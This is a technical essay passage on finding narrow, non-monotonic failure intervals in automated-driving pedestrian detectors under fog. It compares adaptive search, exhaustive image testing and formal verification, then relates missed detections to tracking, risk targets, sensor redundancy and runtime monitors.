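Finer steps and random offsets make a sweep more likely to hit a failure interval, but the tester still picks the values in advance and has no proven limit on how fast the detector's confidence changes between them. Some methods use the results so far to choose the next test. Others cover every value in a range, either by running the detector on every distinct image or by calculating with ranges of numbers. None of these methods assumes that thicker fog is always harder for the detector, but only those that cover every value can rule out a narrow failure interval.

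### Comparing neighbouring intensities

The method that needs the fewest new tests starts with results the tester already has. For each image, the tester sorts the results by intensity and flags every failure that is followed by a pass. In the running example, a sweep in steps of 0.01 gives a pass at 0.12, failures at 0.13 and 0.14, and a pass at 0.15. The tester repeats these four tests to rule out random noise, then bisects the two gaps where the result changes. Four tests in each gap place the lower edge of the failure range between 0.1256 and 0.1263 and the upper edge between 0.1456 and 0.1463.

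A sweep in steps of 0.025 finds no failure, because the detector passes at both 0.125 and 0.150, but the tester can still compare the confidences. With the slope assumed earlier, confidence falls from 0.62 at 0.100 to about 0.505 at 0.125, and it is 0.52 at 0.150. A rule that flags any drop of more than 0.1 between neighbours would flag the one between 0.100 and 0.125, and a further test nearby, at 0.1375, would fail.

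This works only if the failure affects the confidence at a tested value. When the suppression of overlapping boxes causes the failure, the kept box may look normal on both sides of the interval, so the tester can log the discarded boxes as well. In the earlier example with two candidate boxes, the good box scored only 0.01 higher than the bad one at an intensity of 0.10, which is a reason to test more values near that intensity. If nothing stands out, the results at the tested values are consistent with each other, but this does not show whether the system fails between them.

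### Search with a statistical model

Choosing tests for automated vehicles by search is a large field. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed 86 papers from 2017 to 2020 alone. A common tool for such searches is the Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an expected result and a standard deviation for every untested value. It rests on an assumption about how similar the results at two intensities x and x′ are. One usual choice for their correlation is

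exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. The tester can use the model for Bayesian optimisation, choosing the next test where confidence might be lowest. The model can also be used for level-set estimation, which aims to classify every intensity as passing or failing, so the tester chooses the next test where the classification is most uncertain.

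Suppose the detector returns a confidence of 0.62 at intensities 0.1 and 0.2. Before any test, the model's predicted confidence is 0.62 at every intensity, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The tester counts an untested intensity as passing if the predicted confidence minus two standard deviations is at least 0.5. With only these two tests, the model gives the following values for the midpoint, 0.15.

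| Length scale | Standard deviation | Lower limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.58 | count as passing |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.48 | test |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.38 | test |

With a length scale of 0.1, the search skips the whole gap and misses the failure interval from 0.126 to 0.146. With 0.05, it tests 0.15 and gets 0.52. The lower limit is then just above 0.5 throughout the gap, so the search stops and also misses the interval. With 0.02, it also tests 0.125 and then 0.1375, where the detector fails.

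Software usually estimates the length scale from the results. But six results that vary gently over steps of 0.1 fit a long length scale well, and they contain almost no information about a dip 0.02 wide. A cautious tester would set a short length scale by hand, but the search would then need many more tests and hardly differ from a fine grid. If every test returned 0.62, the model would need a test about every 1.8 length scales to rule out a failure between 0 and 0.5. That means about 14 tests for a length scale of 0.02 and 56 for 0.005.

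Bayesian optimisation can miss the interval for a second reason. Confidence is probably lowest in the thickest fog, so a search over the full scale from 0 to 1 concentrates its tests on the part of the failure set above 0.60. The search then finds where the detector does worst, but a developer needs to know every place where it fails.

### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a program searches for failures by choosing disturbances step by step. Researchers first applied the method to decision-making systems, such as planners. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) extended it to perception in *How Do We Fail?*, using recorded lidar data and a software model of rain.

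At each time step, the program picks a random seed, which the rain model uses to remove, shift or add lidar points. The perception software processes the altered points and updates its list of vehicles. The program's reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, with a large penalty if the recording ends without a failure. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole series' probability, so the most probable series of disturbances that ends in a failure has the highest total reward. To find it, the program builds a tree of possible series and uses most of its runs on the branches that have scored well so far.

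In a simpler demonstration of such a search, the program could only delete lidar points on one chosen vehicle. Each point had a deletion probability of 0.1, so every extra deletion made a disturbance nine times less likely. The program deleted no points at first, then deleted 15 from the front of the vehicle. The detector's estimate of the vehicle's heading changed by almost 180 degrees, and the prediction software forecast that the vehicle would drive the wrong way.

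Delecki and colleagues' main experiment used 123 clear-weather scenes from nuScenes, with up to 2,000 search iterations per scene. A failure was a lost vehicle, a position error above 2 metres, or a predicted path that ended more than 15 metres from the real one. In heavy rain of 20 to 40 mm per hour, the search found failures in 51.2% of scenes, or 63 of the 123, against 25.1% for random sampling. In rain of 5 to 15 mm per hour, the figures were 31.7% and 22.1%.

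The reward is higher for probable disturbances than for extreme ones, which suits a tester worried about light rain or light fog. But the search returns at most one failure per scene, so it does not map the failure set. The totals also do not show whether any scene failed in the lighter rain and passed in the heavier. In 60 scenes the search found no failure in heavy rain, but a different search or a larger budget might have found one.

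### Reporting the whole failure set

An adaptive search is hard to judge because the tester normally doesn't know what it missed. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) could check theirs in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* because they also ran the complete grid. They tested a learned controller rather than a detector. It performs the J-turn, in which a car driving backwards spins through 180 degrees and continues forwards. The grid had 1,152 combinations of six parameters, including weather, the reverse speed at which steering begins and the heading at which the car starts to counter-steer.

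The failure region was the set of all grid points at which the controller failed, and its boundary was the set of all passing points with at least one failing neighbour. A trial passed if the car turned by 180 degrees, plus or minus 10, and had stopped spinning and sliding by the end. The controller had succeeded in about 90% of trials under the conditions in which it was developed, but on the grid it passed 195 trials, or 16.9%.

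No single threshold describes where those 195 lie. When counter-steering began at 90 degrees, the controller failed every trial at a reverse speed of 6 metres per second, passed a good share at 10, and failed every trial again at 14 and 18, so it would be wrong to report that the manoeuvre works "up to 10 metres per second". The pass rate also did not fall steadily as road friction decreased across the weather settings. It was 20.1% on clear and cloudy days with a friction of 0.9, 4.9% in fog with 0.85, and 22.6% in rain with 0.6. However, the car was already rolling slowly at the start of the fog trials, so Chandra Shekar and colleagues could not tell whether the fog setting or the rolling caused the drop.

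The adaptive search starts at the corners of the grid, where every ordered parameter has its lowest or highest value. Where one of two tested points on a line passes and the other fails, it bisects the gap between them. It then tests the middle of the grid and every neighbour of each passing point. Replayed on the recorded results, the search used 631 trials and found 181 of the 195 passing points. The other 14 lay in two small islands at high reverse speeds. The search had tested 36 of the 96 conditions around one island and 32 of the 96 around the other, and every condition it tested there had failed.

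These were isolated regions of success surrounded by failure. For a detector, the concern is isolated regions of failure surrounded by success, but the geometry is the same. Starting at the corners makes sense if failures come from extremes, but the search then finds an isolated region only if a probe happens to land in it. The Scenario Coverage Index, which counts the levels tested for each parameter, was at its maximum of 1 for this search, even though the search had found only 92.8% of the boundary. Computing that percentage requires the full grid.

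The same definitions work for the fog sweep. If the tester covers the scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, the results can go into the safety case in several forms.

| What the tester reports | Value | What the reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | 0.13 | no fog above 0.12 is safe |
| Threshold from binary search | about 0.60 | all fog up to 0.60 is safe |
| Failure set | 0.13 to 0.14, and 0.61 to 1 | two separate problems |
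| Boundary | 0.12, 0.15 and 0.60 | where to test more finely |

Reporting the failure set takes one more line than reporting a threshold and prevents both wrong conclusions. The report should also give the pass criterion, the seed and the widest untested gap, here 0.01, because readers otherwise can't tell a range where the detector passed from one that wasn't tested. For a set of images, the tester can add the number of images on which the detector fails and then recovers during the sweep, which an average curve doesn't show.

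### Running every distinct image

Each pixel in a digital image has an integer position and, in the usual format, whole-number brightness values from 0 to 255. If a tester changes a fog setting by a millionth, every pixel will usually round to the same value, and the detector receives an identical image. A continuous range of settings therefore produces a finite number of images, and in principle a tester can test the detector on all of them.

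In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) built a tool called VeriVis on this idea. It first computes the critical parameter values, the settings at which at least one pixel changes. For rotation, it follows each pixel along its circle around the image centre and records every angle at which the pixel's rounded position changes. It then sorts these angles and runs the network once for each. Between two neighbouring critical values, the image is the same as at one of them, so any failure there also occurs at a tested angle.

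The number of runs depends on the kind of change. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, changing the brightness by up to 100 levels either way gives about 200 distinct images, while rotating by up to 2 degrees either way gives at most 95,496. On a 2017 laptop, testing the classifier VGG-19 took 5 seconds per picture for the brightness range and about 12 minutes for the rotations. The members of each equivalence class are identical images, so they are truly equivalent, unlike the members of classes that testers draw by judgement.

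Pei and colleagues tested the classifier MobileNet on 100,000 images, using every permitted setting of four transformations. Each transformation had only three or four settings, but MobileNet kept its original answer under all of a transformation's settings for just 28.5% to 34.6% of the images, depending on the transformation.

The complete record also shows how the failures are distributed. When the researchers blurred one picture, MobileNet's failures began at a threshold amount of blurring and continued above it. When they changed the brightness of another picture, they found no obvious pattern in the values that caused failures. Because the tests left no gaps between values, this is direct evidence that a network can fail and recover along a single intensity scale. However, it comes from one picture and an old classifier, and a failure here means that the network's answer differed from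 its own original answer. The researchers also simulated fog by smoothing a fog mask by different amounts and laying it over the picture. This produced hundreds of failures across three systems, but the parameter they varied was the amount of smoothing, not the density of the fog.

For the fog in the running example, the time needed to test every distinct image depends on how the tool renders fog. Suppose it adds a uniform white haze that leaves 47% of the contrast at an intensity of 0.5. Pixels that start at the same brightness then change together. A black value rises by 135 levels and brighter values rise by less, so the steps for all 256 starting values add up to at most about 17,300 distinct images. Testing them at ten images a second takes half an hour. If the fog depends on distance, as it should, pixels of equal brightness change at different settings. An image of 300 by 300 pixels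 has 270,000 colour values, and if each changes by 100 levels on average, there are up to 27 million distinct images. Testing that many would take 31 days at the same rate, or 44 hours at the 170 images a second that Pei and colleagues reached with VGG-19.

If no image caused a failure, that would rule out any failure interval, however narrow, for that pedestrian and that fog tool. Adding a second parameter would multiply the number of images. The list of images is complete only if the tool rounds its output to whole numbers and uses a fixed seed.

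### Calculating with ranges instead of values

Formal verification replaces individual tests with a proof about a whole range of inputs. The basic technique, bound propagation, sends a lower and an upper limit through the network instead of a single number. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, introduces networks with a tiny example that has one input:

f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1)

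If x lies between −1 and 1, then 2x + 1 lies between −1 and 3. The second step turns negative numbers into 0, so this one calculation bounds the output between 0 and 3 for infinitely many inputs.

With more than one path through the network, the limits become too wide. Take an invented detector whose confidence depends on the fog intensity i through two units:

a = max(0, i − 0.1)

b = max(0, i − 0.2)

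confidence = 0.8 − 2a + 2b

Confidence is 0.8 in light fog, falls to 0.6 at an intensity of 0.2 and stays there, so the detector always passes at a threshold of 0.5. For fog intensities from 0 to 0.5, a lies between 0 and 0.4, and b between 0 and 0.3. The lowest confidence calculated from these ranges is 0.8 − 0.8 + 0 = 0. That would require a to be at its highest while b is at its lowest, which can't happen because both depend on the same fog intensity. The bound of 0 is correct, but it is too low to show that the detector passes.

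One remedy is to split the range. From 0.2 to 0.225, a is at most 0.125 and b is at least 0, which gives a lower limit of 0.55 on the output. Checking twenty pieces of this width proves that the detector passes everywhere from 0 to 0.5. Splitting helps because the limits get closer to the true output as the range shrinks. For the methods that *Verified SHAP* (2026) considers, the limits equal the true output when the range is a single input.

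The other remedy is to bound each value with straight lines instead of plain numbers. When i is above 0.2, a is exactly i − 0.1 and b is i − 0.2, so the fog terms cancel and the confidence is 0.6, with no further splitting. When i is below 0.2, b is 0 and a never rises above the line 0.5i, so the confidence is at least 0.8 − i, which is 0.6 or more. Two pieces are therefore enough. Current tools combine both remedies in a procedure called branch-and-bound, which computes these linear limits, splits the problem where they are too loose, and repeats. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extends branch-and-bound to networks whose units are not simple cut-offs at zero.

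If the upper limit on confidence for a piece is below 0.5, the detector fails on the entire piece. With enough splitting, the tester gets a proven failure set, except for thin undecided strips at its edges.

### Proofs over a range of rotations

A range of angles or fog intensities has to become a range of images before a tool can propagate it. DeepG, a method that Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, does this for rotation and similar changes. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, explain its steps and present a faster version, Super-DeepG:

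1. Rotate the image by a few sample angles from a small range.
2. For each pixel, fit one straight line below the sampled brightness values and one above them.
3. Calculate how fast the pixel's brightness can change with the angle, and move the lines apart until they enclose every value between the samples too.
4. Propagate all images between the lines through the network.

Step 3 needs a Lipschitz constant only for the rotation, whose formula is known. An ordinary sweep cannot cover the gaps between tested values because the network's constant is unknown, but step 4 removes the need for that constant.

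Cohen and colleagues tested image classifiers on the first 100 test images of each dataset. On handwritten digits, the classifier recognised 98 images without rotation, and Super-DeepG certified all 98 for every rotation up to 30 degrees either way, splitting the range into pieces of 1 degree. This took 0.40 seconds per image, compared with 211 seconds for DeepG. On the small colour images of CIFAR10, with rotations up to 10 degrees, Super-DeepG certified 65 of the 74 images that the classifier recognised.

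A missing proof is not evidence of a failure. The network may fail at some angle on the nine other digits, or the limits may have been too loose to rule this out. With pieces of 6 degrees instead of 1, the same method certified only 86 of the digits, although neither the network nor the rotations had changed.

Fog is easier to enclose than rotation. By the formula given earlier, an object darker than the fog brightens along a curve that always bends the same way. A chord therefore lies below the curve and a tangent above it, so step 3 is unnecessary. For a dark pedestrian at 25 metres and a piece of the fog range 0.01 wide, the two lines are less than a hundredth of a brightness level apart, so almost all the difficulty is in the network.

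### What size of detector a proof can cover

Cohen and colleagues, from Airbus and the French research laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their method so far handles only classifiers, and they name detection as the next step. *ROSAR* (2024), on objects in sonar images, defines a property for the detector YOLOX that requires a box to keep its class and enough confidence under any small disturbance. It describes verifying networks of this size as infeasible in most cases with limited resources.

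The annual competition for verification tools gives an idea of the scale. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark based on YOLOv2, an early YOLO detector, with its main part replaced by a much smaller network. The input image is 52 by 52 pixels, too small to fit the pedestrian in the running example, who is 68 pixels tall at 25 metres. A tool has to prove that the network still outputs at least one box for the object with enough confidence under bounded changes to the pixels. This property does not cover the suppression of overlapping boxes, so a detector could satisfy it and still discard the good box in favour of a bad one.

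The tools have improved since the early competitions, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. They also point out that many tools reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round at every step, and the rounding differs between programs. Close to the threshold, a tool can therefore prove that a network passes even though running the network produces a failure. The organisers recompute every claimed failure in one fixed software environment. This makes the verdict repeatable, but the car may run a program that rounds differently. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a correct one.

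Some methods give up proving properties of the network so that they can analyze large systems. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) replaces the network with a table of how often it errs under each condition and verifies the rest of the system exactly. The paper's aircraft-taxiing network estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones, so each condition got its own table. This method works for a network of any size. But a single table for "fog" would average over the failure interval, and the tester would have to know already that light fog was a problem to give it a separate table.

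### The methods compared

The resource requirements below are for one pedestrian and fog from 0 to 0.5, except those for stress testing and bound propagation, which come from the experiments described above.

| Method | Assumption | Cost | What a clean result proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing neighbours | a failure affects a tested value | the sweep, plus about twelve tests per interval found | no recovery among the tested values |
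| Gaussian-process search | the length scale is right | about 14 tests at a length scale of 0.02, 56 at 0.005 | a failure is unlikely if the model is right |
| Adaptive stress testing | the reward leads to failures | up to 2,000 iterations per scene | this search found no failure |
| Running every distinct image | whole-number pixels, fixed seed | about 17,300 images for uniform haze, up to 27 million for fog that depends on distance | no failure at any intensity, for this image and tool |
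| Bound propagation | a known formula for the perturbation, negligible rounding | seconds for small classifiers, mostly infeasible for full-size detectors | no violation of the stated property in the range, for this image and tool |

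## What a missed detection means for the vehicle and the safety case

A failure interval that no test has found may still be harmless. The car hits a pedestrian only if the missed detections delay braking, which depends on how long they last and when they occur. Their duration depends mainly on whether the parameter changes as the car approaches.

### How long a miss lasts

As the car approaches a pedestrian, the distance between them changes with each image. If the detector misses the pedestrian only between 32 and 30 metres, the miss lasts 0.14 seconds at 50 km/h, or about four images at 30 images a second. Tracking software links detections from one image to the next and predicts where each object will be, so it can keep the pedestrian on the object list through such a gap. The car in the running example doesn't have to react until it is 23 metres away, so this miss would do no harm even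 without tracking.

At shorter range, detecting a pedestrian two metres late can matter. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van when the car is 23 metres away, but the detector doesn't find them until the car is 21 metres away. The tracker has no earlier detection to extend, so the car brakes two metres late and is still doing about 18 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian.

Fog, sun elevation and clothing barely change during an approach. A car that first has a clear line of sight to the pedestrian at 60 metres takes 2.7 seconds to get to 23 metres away and records about 80 images in that time. If the detector fails in this fog at every distance, it misses the pedestrian in all of them, and the tracker never gets a detection to start from.

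The running example's failure interval, from 0.126 to 0.146, comes from a sweep at 25 metres, which doesn't show what happens at other distances. The detector may fail whenever fog leaves between 80% and 83% of the contrast, which is the range this interval produces at 25 metres. If so, thinner fog would cause the same failure farther away, and thicker fog would cause it closer in.

| Fog intensity | Distances at which the detector fails | Duration at 50 km/h |
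|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 63 to 73 m | 0.7 s |
| 0.136 | 23 to 27 m | 0.3 s |
| 0.3 | 10 to 12 m | 0.1 s |

Every miss is then short, and a tracker could fill in most of them. But if the network fails because of the general look of light fog, for example because the training images lacked it, the miss lasts for the whole approach. Repeating the sweep at 40 metres would show which explanation is right, because the interval would move to between 0.079 and 0.091 if contrast is the cause and stay where it was if the look of the fog is.

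### From detection scores to driving

Few researchers have altered the sensor data of a real car while it drives itself. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) did so in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, using a Volkswagen Passat on a 450-metre public street with parked cars, three bends and no lane markings. They collected 41 camera effects and 31 lidar effects and first applied them to a recording of the route. They then ran 119 driving tests at 20 km/h, using only the effects their computer could add fast enough. This excluded the camera fog effect, which took 288 milliseconds per image against a limit of 33.

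The car used two driving systems in turn. In one, a network turned camera images directly into steering commands without listing any objects. The other found obstacles geometrically, by grouping nearby lidar points, and planned a path around them. Neither system had a learned object detector, so the results show how perception errors affect driving, but not how often a pedestrian detector makes such errors.

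For lidar, the researchers measured retention, the share of originally detected objects that the system still detected after the disturbance. The table compares the lowest retention in the recording with what happened on the street, where each effect had up to three levels.

| Lidar effect | Lowest retention | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Random thinning of points | 65% | completed its only drive |
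| Fewer laser beams | 65% | collided at two of three levels |
| Simplified fog | 52% | collided at all three levels |
| Uniform noise | 90% | collided at one of two levels |
| Impulse noise | 95% | failed at all three levels |

Thinning the points and removing laser beams reduced detection retention equally, but only removing beams led to collisions. Impulse noise removed at most about 5% of detections, but the car failed every time. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that strong degradation of the detector is neither necessary nor sufficient for the vehicle to fail.

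The two kinds of measurement were correlated, but too weakly for choosing which effects to test on the road. Across effects and levels, the rank correlation with the failure rate was 0.40 for the loss of lidar detections and 0.56 for the camera network's steering error, where 1 would mean identical rankings. None of the five camera settings with the largest steering error in the recording was among the five worst on the street.

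Retention doesn't measure when detections go missing, which may explain part of the mismatch. During the drives, vehicles briefly vanished from the object list. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that even brief misses can cause a collision, and that repeated ones can keep the planner from settling on a path. They note that in several cases the car strayed farther from its normal line before a failure than in successful drives. They didn't isolate a single miss to test this explanation, but it is a good reason not to assume that every four-image gap is harmless. A developer has to show that the tracker and planner in that particular car can bridge such a gap.

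The drives can't show whether a car that copes with a strong disturbance would fail under a weaker one. Camera effects had levels from 1, the weakest, to 5. The team started at level 5, went down one level after each failure, and stopped at the first success, so they never tested the levels below it. The lidar results are listed in the same order, but the text describes some failures at the end of the list as being at "intensity 1". If 1 is the weakest lidar level, the car failed at weak levels and passed at stronger ones. That would contradict the stated order of testing, so a labelling error or a reversed scale is more likely.

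The recording contains better evidence of non-monotonic behaviour. Steering error rose clearly with severity for 32 camera effects, but it fell for an overlay of detected edges and peaked at a middle level for lightning and zigzag lines, although with zigzag lines it was tiny throughout. The car completed its drive at level 5 with all three of these effects, so the team never drove at the weaker levels, where the error in the recording had been larger. Working down from the highest level saves expensive road time, but it assumes that higher severity is harder for the car, and here it skipped some of the drives most likely to refute that assumption.

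A single drive is also weak evidence. In another experiment on the same street, three drives with the same camera network on a wet road ended in one lane departure, one collision and one success. Across all the real adverse conditions (a wet road, mud on the windscreen, sun glare and raindrops), this network failed in 11 of 12 drives. A copy trained further on disturbed images completed all 12. The result is encouraging for retraining as a remedy, although both networks had learned to drive on this street.

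### Small obstacles detected, large ones missed

A study of a simulated shunting locomotive gives a clearer example of the severity premise failing in a closed loop. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, divided the ODD of a Munich freight yard into small sections, each covering one stretch of track and one manoeuvre in clear weather around midday. They used cubes as obstacles instead of listing every animal and object that might be on the track. The cubes' edges ranged from 0.5 metres, the size of the smallest object the system must recognise, to 3 metres, roughly the size of a freight wagon. In most runs, the locomotive had to stop for a cube on its own track or pass one on a neighbouring track.

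The 56 runs included every cube size in steps of 0.5 metres. The system reliably detected cubes up to 1.5 metres, lost them intermittently near 2 metres, and missed the cubes of 2.5 and 3 metres. Schäfer and Cichon attribute this to the default settings of the software that clusters the lidar points. Such software often has an upper limit on the number of points in a cluster, which would explain the pattern.

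A tester who assumed small obstacles were the hardest to detect would have tested the 0.5-metre cube, seen the locomotive stop, and missed a failure with a wagon-sized obstacle. The failure continues to the end of the tested range rather than occupying an interval within it, and the clustering software isn't learned. The example still shows that an order of difficulty that seems obvious can be wrong, even for simple software.

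Some runs failed although the system had detected the cube. The locomotive stopped unnecessarily for a cube on the neighbouring track because its map had only 27 points for 1.5 kilometres of track and showed the curves in the wrong place. These runs would have passed a sweep that tested only the detector.

Dividing the ODD into small sections makes clear where each result applies. The cubes are harder to apply to the pedestrian detector, because a network trained to find people can't be expected to detect a cube.

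### Three claims about the same tests

Suppose the pedestrian detector has passed at fog intensities of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The developer could describe this result in the safety case in three ways.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Are the six passes enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe up to intensity 0.5 | passes over the whole range, or a pass at 0.5 and proof that failures are monotonic | no |
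| No failure found at the tested values | the test log, the pass criterion and the seed | yes |
| Failure probability below p under the stated distribution | enough random draws from that distribution | no, because the tester picked the values |

The detector in the running example fails between 0.126 and 0.146, so the claim "safe up to 0.5" is false. Developers still have a practical reason to want such a claim, because the car needs a limit at which to stop driving itself.

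The statement "No failure found at the tested values" is true but covers only six images. It is more useful if the developer also reports the widest gap between tested values, because an undetected failure interval can't be wider than that gap.

Whether the probability claim is true depends on the distribution of fog. The same detector fails on 4% of fog values drawn evenly from 0 to 0.5, but in only 0.14% of hours in the invented weather record. A claim of "below 1%" is therefore true for the weather record but not for the even distribution.

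### A noise limit for each driving situation

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, propose limits of the "safe up to x" kind. They tested Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter network that takes camera images and outputs a planned path and a written explanation. They added random noise to 1,996 recorded clips at strengths of 10, 30, 50 and 70, and measured the error as the average distance between the planned path and the path driven. The limit for each driving situation is the highest strength at which the mean error stays less than 15% above the error without noise.

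The limit was 50 with all clips pooled. It was the same in two of the seven driving situations, higher in four and lower in one. The 95% interval in the table shows how much the limit varies when the clips are randomly resampled.

| Situation | Clips | Noise limit | 95% interval | Severe changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 30 to 70 | 3.0% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 8.8% |
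| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 11.8% |
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 | 10 to 70 | 2.9% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 30 to 70 | 3.3% |
| Right turn | 40 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 6.8% |
| Moving right around an obstacle | 7 | 30 | 30 to 70 | 13.6% |

The last column also covers fog and changes in brightness. Among cases where the disturbance changed the written explanation, it gives the share in which the planned path moved far enough to fall into the top two of six severity bands. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that failures can be severe even where the noise limit is high. The network tolerates more noise at stop signals than in lane keeping, but when its explanation changes at a stop signal, a severe change of path is four times as likely. They suggest that a traffic light remains recognisable in heavy noise, but that confusing "stop" with "go" changes the path completely. They therefore want each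 entry in an ODD specification to include both the noise limit and the share of severe path changes. They had no data on collisions, so "severe" refers only to the distance between two planned paths.

The limits depend on several assumptions. Each limit is the highest strength that stays within the budget, even if lower strengths exceed it. A situation that exceeded the budget at 30 and met it again at 70 would get a limit of 70. The pooled error rises steadily with noise, but earlier examples showed that an average can do so while individual results recover. Nobody tested strengths between the four levels.

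The mean can also hide serious failures. Suppose that without noise the error is 2 metres in each of 100 clips, so the budget is 2.3 metres. If noise raises the error to 7 metres in five clips and leaves the rest unchanged, the mean is 2.25 metres, and the situation counts as safe at that noise strength.

Some limits also depend on very small differences. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj recomputed the pooled limit from the 1,558 clips in the table, the mean error at a strength of 70 was 2.214 metres against a budget of 2.209. That half-centimetre difference decided whether the limit was 50 or 70. For lane keeping, the 95% interval covers all four tested strengths. The study makes a good case that one limit doesn't suit every situation, but its numbers are not yet precise enough to serve as limits for a car. The researchers call the analysis exploratory.

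### How much failure a risk target allows

A failure probability is useful once the developer knows how much failure is acceptable. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 accepts several ways to justify a target for acceptable risk, such as reducing the risk as far as reasonably possible, matching comparable systems already in use, or showing that the system reduces risk overall (a positive risk balance). The standard sets no minimum confidence level, and its worked example uses 67%. At that level, the zero-failure formula requires 1.1 million kilometres of driving, compared with 3 million at 95%.

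Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW set targets for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. They use the positive risk balance. For each level of injury, the system's rate multiplied by a safety factor must be lower than the rate for human drivers. In their invented example, a billion hours of human driving lead to 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. For dangers that arise suddenly, they calculate the system's rate as

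injuries per hour = dangerous situations per hour × P(wrong reaction) × P(collision) × P(injury)

Each probability assumes that the preceding event has happened. To apply the formula to the fog example, suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car once every 100 hours, and 0.14% of hours have fog inside the failure interval. Suppose also that the detector misses the pedestrian for the whole approach, that half of these encounters end in a collision, and that one collision in five causes a severe or fatal injury. The rate is then

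0.01 × 0.0014 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is about nine times the human rate in the motorway example, which is used here only for comparison. A failure that occurs in 0.14% of hours would barely affect the detector's average accuracy, but it could exceed the risk budget several times over. If the same interval caused only short gaps that the tracker bridged, the probability of a wrong reaction would be close to 0 and the risk might be acceptable. A developer therefore has to know how long the misses last before dismissing an interval because its fog is rare.

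### Redundant sensors

The best argument for tolerating an undetected interval is that the car doesn't rely on the camera alone. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar that brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. To avoid treating zero misses as proof of perfection, the researchers add 1 to the misses and 2 to the encounters, which gives failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two of them fail together is

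p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The developer would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate by testing the car as a whole. The redundant design reduces the number of tests by a factor of 100, provided that the failures are independent.

In the fog example, the camera misses every pedestrian inside the failure interval, so the car brakes only if the lidar and the radar both detect the pedestrian. The value of the redundancy then depends on how well those two sensors work in this fog.

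| Lidar misses in this fog | Radar misses in this fog | Vote fails | Severe or fatal injuries per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 20% | 0.2% | 20% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

The rate is far below the yardstick of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ in the first row and almost twice the yardstick in the second, even though only the lidar has become worse. The problem wouldn't show up in the lidar's overall miss rate, which is still excellent if it misses 20% of pedestrians in 0.14% of hours.

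Werling and colleagues warn about such common causes. For instance, radar and lidar can both fail to separate a stationary object from its background, and rain shortens the detection distance and lengthens the braking distance. They propose identifying each common cause and estimating the failure probabilities separately for it. This works for known causes, but a developer who doesn't know about the failure interval can't compute a separate miss rate for it.

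Their search for influential conditions might not find the interval either. In their worked example, engineers test each factor at a low and a high level, such as no rain and 3 mm of rain per hour, and fit a straight line to the results. If a sensor failed only at around 1 mm per hour, neither test would reveal the failure. Adding middle levels would help, but the engineers would again have to decide how many.

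Betschinske and colleagues also object that redundancy reduces the required testing only if the channels share no failure modes, and that engineers can hardly judge this without detailed knowledge of the system. They add that a fully independent second channel for a function as complex as automatic emergency braking usually costs too much.

### Monitors and field data

A runtime monitor checks the perception system while the car is driving and triggers a safe reaction, such as slowing down, when it finds a problem. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, explain that the detector's own confidence score isn't enough because networks can be wrong with high confidence. Many monitors therefore check whether an image differs from the training data, but this check can flag unfamiliar images that pose no danger and miss dangerous errors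 on familiar ones.

Light fog is a difficult case for such a monitor. An image with a fog intensity of 0.13 differs only slightly from one taken in clear air, so a monitor that raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold may do so at 0.5, where the detector works, but not at 0.13, where it fails. Such a threshold relies on the severity premise again. A monitor that compares the sensors avoids this problem. If the lidar detects an obstacle on the road and the camera does not, the car can slow down even if no one knew about the failure interval. However, the car will also brake unnecessarily more often, because a laser reading alone can't distinguish a pedestrian from other moving objects.

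ISO 21448 also requires the developer to keep monitoring the system after release and to check whether the risk estimate was accurate. Werling and colleagues mention one possible response, which is to switch the system off on certain stretches of road. A developer could also switch it off within a certain range of visibility.

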